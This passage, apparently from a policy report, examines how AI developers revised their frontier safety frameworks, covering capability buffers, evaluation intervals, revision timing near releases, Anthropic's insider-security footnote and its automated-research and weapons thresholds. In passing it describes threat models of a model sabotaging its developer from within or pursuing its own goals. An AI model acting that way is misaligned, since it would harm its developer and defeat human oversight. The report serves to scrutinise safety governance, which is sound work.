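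That finding depends on the part of the coding that is hardest to do consistently. Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a first pass through all 710 entries and then reviewed the doubtful ones. The coding was checked with three repeat runs and two other Claude models, but no other person coded the entries independently, and Zhu had designed the rules and knew the hypothesis. The two other models' coding closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker. On whether the developer had announced the change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which is also where the gap between weakenings and strengthenings appears.

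The lenient rate depends heavily on how disputed entries are classified. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined them, mainly because many silent changes were reclassified as partly announced. The strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings narrowed but remained. Models from a company whose framework is in the study did all the checking. Zhu has released the coding sheets, so people with no such connection can repeat the work.

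### Scoring frameworks instead of counting changes

A different method is to grade each framework against a fixed standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that a company "may consider" something. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means many of the missing promises already appear in a competitor's framework.

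Two companies revised their frameworks during the research. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them and promised to notify law enforcement immediately. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications and that it "may notify" law enforcement. xAI's scores for outside verification and for escalating problems fell as a result.

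The SaferAI study also gives the date of a model release relative to a framework change, which Zhu's count lacks. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests were above those thresholds, and the August version of the framework removed them. The order of events doesn't prove that the results prompted the removal, and a draft is a weaker promise than a final policy. But it would be worth checking for the same sequence in every revision in Zhu's table.

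SaferAI lists only the xAI changes that lowered the company's scores. Zhu counted 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 7 additions in the same revision, which is still a net loosening of existing promises but less one-sided than SaferAI's list. The two studies are not fully independent, because Zhu used some of SaferAI's examples to calibrate the coding.

The scores also show that a framework with a high rate of weakening can still be strong compared with its rivals. OpenAI loosened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed in April 2025, yet its revised framework scored 33%, the second highest of the twelve. Companies that have promised very little have few commitments they could weaken. Five of the twelve frameworks had no revisions for Zhu to count, and four of those five scored 18% or less.

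Neither study examines the companies' internal practices. The SaferAI researchers point out that a developer might strengthen its practice while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse.

### Structural secrecy or decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in developers' accounts. One is structural secrecy, the unintended concealment that Vaughan described at NASA. The people who write a changelog describe the revision theme by theme, as they understood it. They may know that the company made its security requirements "less prescriptive" without having listed every promise this affected. This would explain the many partly announced changes, but not why weakenings should be harder to spot than strengthenings.

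The other explanation comes from organisational sociology. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures that outsiders approve of but keep them separate from their daily work, a practice called decoupling. A hospital might have an impressive complaints procedure that rarely affects how its doctors behave. An organisation that maintains a structure for show has a reason to publicise what it adds and say less about what it loosens, which fits the gap that Zhu found.

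The fit is loose, however. Decoupling concerns the difference between what an organisation displays and what it does, whereas Zhu compared two things that developers display, the framework and the announcement. A company trying to hide a weakening would also risk exposure by publishing the full text, where anyone could find the change. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and suggests that the writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts of a framework, which would explain the pattern without either theory.

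Early drafts of a changelog could help explain why the published version doesn't mention that a promise became weaker. If the writers never noticed the change, structural secrecy is the better explanation. If an early draft listed it and someone cut it before publication, decoupling is more likely.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both make developers explain revisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must publish a framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They must review it at least once a year and, after a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define a material modification, as another firm, DLA Piper (2025), points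 out. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it is unclear what counts as one.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires somewhat more. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires signatories to include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated" with every update to their safety framework, along with a version number and a date. According to Zhu, they must also reassess the framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

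The Code also requires each signatory to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached, and to justify the estimate. If the company later moves that date, it has to explain the update in the changelog. These requirements could make a shrinking buffer visible, but the AI Office may be the only outsider to see the explanation, since signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only "as necessary", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

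Zhu considers both sets of rules insufficient because a developer can satisfy them by explaining in general terms why it changed its framework, without saying which commitments changed. Under either set, a developer could write that it had "made its safeguards more flexible" and not identify the ten commitments it had weakened.

The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions published before California's law took effect and 67% for the five published afterwards. This doesn't suggest improvement, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, and one of the later ones came from Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. Legal minimums can also lower standards. Microsoft had been reviewing its framework more than once a year, and cited regulation when it cut back to the annual review that California requires.

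Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this duty. Producing one seems to require little work, since the company already has both versions, and it would show auditors earlier weakenings that they would miss if they checked the company only against its latest text. Zhu recognises that a developer could comply in form only, by marking hundreds of edits without flagging the few that matter. Companies might also write vaguer promises to avoid having to report changes to them. Even a complete list would not show whether a revision was justified, so regulators would also need the reasons for it and the dates of any relevant test results.

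These duties are still new. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Zhu mentions no enforcement action over a revised framework in either jurisdiction, but was not looking for any. xAI's revision of June 2026 could be a test case in California. Zhu found 34 material changes to existing commitments, 10 additions and no published explanation. If the law covers xAI and those changes amount to a material modification, the company had to publish a justification by the end of July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a violation, and the company may have published a justification that Zhu did not find.

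## Evaluation intervals and capability buffers in the frameworks

Some of the numbers that have been removed from safety frameworks measured the safety margin. In their first frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver tied testing to growth in effective compute, so that they would retest a model before it became much more capable. Anthropic and DeepMind also stated how large a buffer they wanted between the test result that would trigger an alarm and the capability they were worried about. These figures are the closest thing in the frameworks to a numerical lead time.

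### How the sixfold buffer worked

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models were then at ASL-2, and it promised to have the ASL-3 security measures in place before it trained a model with ASL-3 capabilities. The hard part was noticing such a model in time, because thorough tests are slow and a model can pass a threshold during a training run.

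Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests would give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the actual threshold.

Suppose, in invented units, that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm is set at 100. A model tested at 99 units doesn't set it off. The next test comes at 396 units and does set off the alarm. Effective compute can still grow about 1.5-fold before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval to leave this margin, so that training could safely continue during the tests.

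If the alarm went off before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If it found that the alarm had gone off too early, with a true buffer of more than sixfold, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

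The buffer was therefore mainly a way to notice danger in time to stop. It gave engineers some time to finish the safeguards, but if they needed longer, Anthropic had to rely on the halt rule. Anthropic expected to make the requirements stricter as the stakes rose, perhaps by testing at every doubling of effective compute or by using a larger buffer.

### What sixfold means in months

How long a buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows *G*-fold in a year, a *B*-fold buffer lasts

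12 × log *B* / log *G* months.

In the opening section's example of normal progress, taken from Anthropic's current policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months (12 × log 6 / log 9) and a fourfold buffer lasts 7.6 months (12 × log 4 / log 9). At double that pace, or 81-fold growth a year, they last 4.9 and 3.8 months.

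| Yearly growth in effective compute | Sixfold | Fourfold | Twofold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (more computation, same algorithms) | 19.6 months | 15.1 months | 7.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 9-fold (Anthropic's example of normal progress) | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 27-fold (one and a half times that pace) | 6.5 months | 5.0 months | 2.5 months | 1.5 months |
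| 81-fold (twice that pace) | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |

(Anthropic's ninefold growth is an illustration and not a measurement, so the months are illustrative too.)

The safeguards in the worked timeline at the start of this report take nine months to build. At ninefold growth, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months, which is just enough if a test catches the model as soon as it reaches the alarm level. At 81-fold growth, the same buffer runs out about four months too early, even though the text of the policy hasn't changed. To get 9.8 months at the faster pace, the developer would need a 36-fold buffer.

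The table describes growth from one generation of models to the next. Within a single training run, a model can use up the buffer much faster. If a run lasts three months and uses computing power at a constant rate, the last sixfold increase in computation takes two and a half months, and the last 1.5-fold increase takes one month. Tests during training were therefore essential to the scheme, because a model tested only when finished could have passed through the whole buffer untested.

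### The review of October 2024

After a year, Anthropic replaced the policy and published an account of where it had fallen short, which is still on the policy's web page (Anthropic (2026)). It had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month interval ended. The delay had given its teams time to get better results out of the models, Anthropic wrote, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". (Elicitation is the work of drawing out everything a model can do.)

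To show that a buffer is sixfold, evaluators have to predict what a model trained with six times as much effective compute could do, and show that it would still fall short of the threshold. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict capabilities confidently, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

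Two other shortfalls concerned the tests themselves. Anthropic had changed the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage arguably required an update. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, but this kind of omission reduces a buffer. If better prompting were worth a doubling of effective compute (an invented figure), a buffer that looked sixfold would be threefold. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, it would last 6 months instead of 9.8.

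Outsiders could not have discovered any of this, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. It could report a delay of three days only because the earlier policy had set a deadline. The version adopted in October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Staff should "ideally" finish within about a month, so it would be hard to establish that they had missed the deadline.

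### Abandoned or corrected?

A critic could say that Anthropic missed two of its numerical targets and then dropped them. Anthropic believes that one had made the tests worse and the other could not be measured. The answers to the four questions from the opening section are mixed.

Anthropic's new evidence was about the tests, and it doesn't support the two changes equally well. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that the three-month interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. That is a good reason to lengthen the interval, but it is less clear why it had to double, since the only delay Anthropic reported was three days.

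Uncertainty about the buffer is a weaker reason for dropping it. When a developer is less sure how far away a threshold is, it needs a larger buffer. In the worked timeline, if the standard deviation of the forecast error rises from 4 months to 6, the developer needs a buffer of 9 months instead of 6 to keep its risk at 7%. Anthropic could have kept an approximate minimum and raised it to allow for the uncertainty. The best argument against doing so is that a precise-looking number based on guesswork might have falsely reassured people.

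The timing of Anthropic's rule change invites suspicion because it followed tests that had fallen short. But Anthropic still classed all its models as ASL-2, and nothing in its review suggests that it needed looser requirements to release a model with worrying test results. The timing would be much more troubling if a model had just triggered a warning in testing.

The 2023 policy had fairly strong approval requirements. The board had to approve any change, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Under the new version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided on releases. The board no longer approved the tests in advance because, according to Anthropic, its most accurate tests changed too often.

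The replacement protections were substantial. Staff now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and if they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, the opposite of what happened on the night before the Challenger launch. Staff also had to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next full round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

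None of this restored the lost time. At ninefold growth a year, crossing a sixfold buffer takes 9.8 months. With tests every three months, a model that narrowly avoids the alarm is tested again within 3 months, which leaves at least 6.8 months' warning. With tests every six months and the same buffer, the minimum falls to 3.8 months. At 81-fold growth, the fourfold trigger prompts a test before six months are up, and the minimum is 1.1 months. The month that Anthropic allowed for testing would use up nearly all of that.

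Lengthening the interval therefore looks justified, but the change went further than the published evidence supported. The removal of the buffer is harder to judge. In at least one domain, Anthropic did not know whether it had a sixfold buffer, so deleting the number may have removed little real protection there, but it also removed the obligation to find out. The 2024 change would look like a sensible pause if Anthropic had since added a better measure to the policy, but the current policy contains none.

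### The numbers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Naver

OpenAI chose a shorter interval than Anthropic. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's 2023 promise to test all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would first fine-tune the models for dangerous capabilities, then test them with and without safeguards. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in 3.8 months, half the time it takes to quadruple.

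The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, ties testing to deployment instead. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and some other systems, such as internal AI agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It tests a model earlier in development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

OpenAI had a reason to stop scheduling tests by training computation. It wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a model might become much more dangerous without its training computation doubling. With more frequent releases, testing before each one may also happen sooner than testing at each doubling.

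The difference matters most for a model that is still in training. The old rule required OpenAI to test it at every doubling, whereas now someone has to suspect a severe risk first. At the Critical level, where OpenAI requires safeguards during development, a test just before release would be too late. The safeguard lead time now depends more on how good a forecast is, and an optimistic forecast can delay both the safeguards and the test that would show they were needed.

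DeepMind's first framework combined a sixfold interval with a buffer of at least sixfold, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the same forum. The framework also called for tests after every three months of fine-tuning. The aim was to keep any model from reaching a threshold between rounds of tests. But if the buffer was exactly sixfold, a model that just avoided the alarm in one round could be at the threshold by the next, leaving DeepMind no margin for analysing the results or finishing the safeguards. Anthropic's numbers left a 1.5-fold margin in the same situation. DeepMind would have needed a ninefold buffer to match that with a sixfold interval.

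Naver's first framework, from 2024, also had a sixfold trigger for testing. Only an English summary of it is public, as Zhu points out, so outsiders cannot check the full wording. DeepMind has since published three new versions of its framework, the latest in April 2026, and Naver issued its second in July 2026.

### What remained in late 2026

The replacements for the numbers are clearest at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still its latest when Zhu collected the frameworks for a study published in September 2026. That version's testing rules contain no compute trigger and no fixed interval in months, and its "appears likely" condition for starting work on safeguards has no numerical threshold.

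Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It has no compute trigger and no capability buffer.

Anthropic's remaining intervals are for publishing. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Since July 2026, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this makes it easier to be thorough, because staff don't have to add very recent developments at short notice. In 2024, it gave much the same reason for the longer testing interval.

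By the time a new report appears, the previous one could therefore describe a situation seven months old. In that time, effective compute would have grown 3.6-fold at Anthropic's normal rate and 13-fold at the doubled rate. The latter is more than twice the old buffer. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, it has 30 days from when it concludes that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These duties should prevent the worst gaps, but the 30 days don't start until Anthropic has reached that conclusion.

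A reader can learn much more from a Risk Report than from a sixfold buffer, including how well the safeguards work and why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. But Anthropic doesn't have to state how far its models are from the next threshold or how long the next safeguards will take to build, and a reader needs both figures to work out the margin. The forecast date that the EU's Code of Practice requires provides part of this information. It also has an advantage over a fixed multiple of effective compute, because a developer that expects faster progress has to move the date earlier.

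## Thresholds and standards changed close to a release

A developer that loosens its framework days before a launch may have fitted the rules to the model, but the timing can also be a coincidence. A company that launches something every few weeks nearly always has a launch coming up, so some of its revisions will fall just before one. The table compares the dates of framework revisions at four developers with the nearest release of a flagship (a new version of the company's leading model). It leaves out each company's first framework.

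| Developer | Revision | Nearest flagship release | Days from revision to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 31 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | −35 |
| Anthropic | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | −19 |
| Anthropic | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 5 |
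| Anthropic | 29 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | −13 |
| Anthropic | 26 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | 8 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February 2025 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 57 |
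| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | – | – |
| xAI | 20 February 2025 | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | −3 |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | −42 |
| xAI | 31 December 2025 | Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | −44 |
| xAI | June 2026 | – | – |

(A minus sign means that the release came first.)

Version 3.4, from July, still seems to have been Anthropic's latest revision in mid-November 2026. In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found nothing on the company's policy page newer than an August risk report.

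### How much is coincidence

With eight evenly spaced flagship releases a year, the 14 days before each launch cover 112 days in total, so a revision made on a random date has a 31% chance of falling in one of these periods. Six of the fourteen revisions with exact dates did. If the dates are independent, chance would account for about four, and the probability of six or more is 24%. If the two revisions dated only by month also fell in these periods, the total would be eight of sixteen, and the probability of eight or more would be 8%.

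The result depends heavily on the assumed pace of releases, and Anthropic released models faster than assumed here in 2026. At twelve releases a year, a random date has a 46% chance of falling in the fortnight before a launch. If all four companies kept that pace, six or seven of the fourteen revisions would, on average, fall in that window by chance. So the dates don't show that developers time their revisions to suit their launches, but they don't rule it out either, because only a very strong pattern would stand out among so few revisions.

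Two of the gaps are a single day, which looks more suspicious, since chance would produce two or more gaps that short only about 4% of the time. But picking the one-day window after seeing the dates makes a coincidence look rarer than it is. The timing also has an ordinary explanation, which is that a company that has just finished a new framework will want its next launch to come under it. OpenAI presented o3 as its first launch under its new framework.

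OpenAI placed o3 below the "High" threshold in every category it was tracking. It had just stopped tracking persuasion, in which several of its earlier models had scored "Medium", so its account of o3 can't show how the model would have scored on persuasion under the old framework.

A two-week window also misses some of the most important changes. xAI removed its thresholds six weeks after releasing a model that exceeded them, and Anthropic dropped a promise about its next safety level 52 days before releasing the model it would have applied to. Judging whether a developer changed a rule to accommodate a model requires reading what changed and checking how the model would have fared under the old wording.

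### The insider footnote

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended one footnote in its policy, concerning the ASL-3 security standard, which requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

The earlier footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from the standard. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people with persistent access to systems that process model weights or the ability to request temporary access. "Basic" insiders, whom the standard still covers, have neither. The main text of the standard still listed "internal employees" among the attackers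 it covered, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have overestimated its coverage.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. The first concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a model crossed it by giving significant help to people with a basic technical education. Anthropic worried that large numbers of users would get access to a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. The second threshold concerned AI that automates AI research. For this one, Anthropic worried that a model would sabotage the company from within, which would not require theft.

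Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the launch. He was fairly sympathetic to the first argument, but pointed out that people may steal a model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that it may then spread to people who want weapons. He rejected the second argument because a model that can do a junior researcher's work could speed up AI development wherever it ends up, so a careless or hostile rival that stole one would add to the danger. The standard would also have to hold until a model reached the next threshold, by which time the weights would be far more valuable than those of Opus 4.

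Anthropic and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about how many employees the revision excluded, a number neither had published. Anthropic wrote of a "relatively small number" of employees who might be capable of theft, and called the revision minor on its policy page. Greenblatt suspected that the excluded group might include much of the technical staff, since many researchers have to work on the weights directly. If so, the change would also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal hackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. He added that asking "could I steal this?" is one of the easiest ways for an employee to judge a company's security, and that this test stops working once the company no longer aims to prevent theft by its employees.

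After the revision, Anthropic no longer had to show that its controls would stop a sophisticated insider, and it no longer claimed they would, but it didn't remove them. It had installed more than 100 new security controls, some of which hinder insiders of every kind. Anyone who wants access to the weights has to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it described these limits as preliminary. As an invented example, if the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 could leave each day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them.

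A second dispute was over whether Anthropic had broken its own policy before changing it. The policy required the higher standard as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Greenblatt reasoned that Anthropic's security measures at that point probably met the new standard but not the old one, since otherwise Anthropic would have had no reason to change the standard. If so, Anthropic was out of compliance until 14 May.

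He also listed ways Anthropic could have complied. It might have met the stricter standard for a while with temporary measures that cost too much to keep up. Or it might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after the revision, in the last eight days before the launch, which he thought would be bad in itself. Anthropic's report on ASL-3 doesn't say when the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. An outsider would need that date to choose between these explanations.

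Greenblatt didn't think Opus 4 itself was very dangerous, and he credited Anthropic for publishing the marked-up text that let him find the change. He thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

Still, the revision does badly on three of the four questions in the opening section. Anthropic cited no new evidence, only an argument about who might steal a model and why, which it could have made in October 2024, when it last reviewed the list of attackers the standard covered. It made the change after months of work on the safeguards, when it must have known what they could and couldn't do. And it offered no new protection against the insiders it had excluded. The revision does better on approval, because the policy required the board to approve any change. On the published record, this looks more like erosion than justified revision, though the margin lost may have been small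 if the excluded group really was small.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic originally promised that by the time it developed models at one AI Safety Level (ASL), it would have defined the tests for the next, because a model just below one threshold may reach the next one quickly. It withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025, when no model yet required ASL-3. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May, and critics complained that the company had dropped the commitment just before having to meet it.

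Anthropic explained that thresholds don't fall into neat levels. A company's models might become dangerously skilled in biology long before they reach a comparable level in automated research, so Anthropic argued that a promise based on whole levels would add complexity without adding safety. It promised instead to reconsider its full list of thresholds every time it moved to a new set of safeguards.

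The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plain sentence under March 2025 about the company's decision not to maintain the old promise. The shorter account of the same revision on the company's web page mentions only the new commitment, so someone who read that alone would have thought the policy had become stricter.

On the day Anthropic withdrew the promise, it also added a higher threshold for weapons, which a model would reach if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. This weakens the critics' complaint about testing, because Anthropic could still test Opus 4 against a threshold above ASL-3, and it concluded that the model didn't need ASL-4 protection. But it had not yet worked out what ASL-4 protection would consist of, so engineers couldn't start building it. Although the old promise covered tests rather than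 safeguards, it did force the company to think about the next level early.

Anthropic never published a full list of ASL-4 controls. In February 2026 it stopped writing such lists for future levels because it now considered them "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

### A research threshold that moved three times

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. The lower was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the upper was the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress as a whole. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main ways the model might pursue its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

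On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6, released five days before, did not cross the lower threshold. But the company added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced the lower threshold with a single, much higher one. The new threshold would be met only if a model did the work of all Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or if the pace of AI progress doubled.

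The change affected later models, because one that could replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. It did not reclassify any model then on sale, since Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold and therefore below the new one. Anthropic also made the change just as the burden of proof it had accepted in 2024 was about to become a disadvantage for the company.

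It would be easy to make too much of this, because crossing the old threshold would have cost Anthropic little. It already had ASL-3 security. And when it launched Opus 4.5 it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, which is close to the affirmative case that the policy would have required. GovAI, whose first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, also noted that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing safeguards. (The same rewrite dropped the company's commitment to pause, a larger matter that belongs to a later section.)

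The new threshold was not easy to test against either. Anthropic made its first attempt in a risk report published in February, which METR (2026) reviewed in May. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement on evidence that emerged after the report, including its own tests.

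Anthropic reworded the threshold twice more. In April it clarified that the pace of progress had to double, not just researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. The July wording requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help. This excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, if AI models had been improving by 10 points a year on some scale, and AI tools kept them at that rate when people working alone would have slowed to 5, the threshold would not be met.

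Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might well stay steady. That is a fair account of the threshold's purpose, but the example was close to Anthropic's actual situation. Zinner recounts that in its August report, the company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the faster progress of 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining it. The company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

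In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found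 most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' findings with the policy and thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Anthropic soon agreed, at least in part. On 2 November, it warned investors in a draft prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

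These dates limit how much delay the rewordings can have caused. Anthropic had declared nothing under the old wording by 8 July, so the July change can have delayed the declaration by four months at most, and perhaps not at all. The February change may have caused a longer delay. If one of the spring's models could have replaced a junior researcher, Anthropic would have had to declare a crossing up to seven months earlier than it did, though of a lower threshold. Anthropic did eventually declare a crossing under the new wording, so it evidently did not choose a threshold it could never reach. But METR's investigation alone took 11 weeks, and when progress runs at twice the usual speed, each month spent deciding whether it has doubled brings two months' worth of ordinary progress.

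### The weapons threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, above the one that requires ASL-3 protection. It rewrote the higher threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps to make and use such a weapon | Stands in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
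| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | As bad as COVID-19 or worse |

The change in the first row makes the threshold harder to reach. A model can significantly help a team of biologists, by finding papers or correcting a protocol, without being able to replace the person who knows how to make the whole project work. The change in the third row makes the threshold easier to reach, because the threshold now covers weapons that the earlier wording left out. The change in the second row could make it harder or easier to reach. A richer team needs less help with money and equipment, but under the new wording the team also has no leading specialist of its own.

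When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote in the system card (the published account of a model's tests) that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model did not reach the threshold for novel weapons. "Significantly uplift" is very close to "significantly help", so on the first row Mythos 5 would apparently have met the February wording, but it did not meet the May wording. To cross the old threshold as a whole, the model would also have had to be able to help make something far worse than COVID-19, and the quoted finding does not show whether it could.

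Of the revisions in the table, this is the one most likely to have changed a model's classification. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". That aim is reasonable because "significantly help" is vague and could describe even a good textbook. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that the company's threshold definitions had become more detailed in general. But two weeks before the launch, Anthropic presumably knew a lot about what Mythos 5 could do, and a developer in that position ought to report the result under both wordings.

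Crossing the threshold would have had moderate practical consequences. If Mythos 5 had crossed it, Anthropic planned to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request, and to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share them with policymakers. The policy also recommends much stronger security at this level, enough to keep out well-resourced attackers, but only as something for the whole industry to adopt.

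### A requirement reinterpreted

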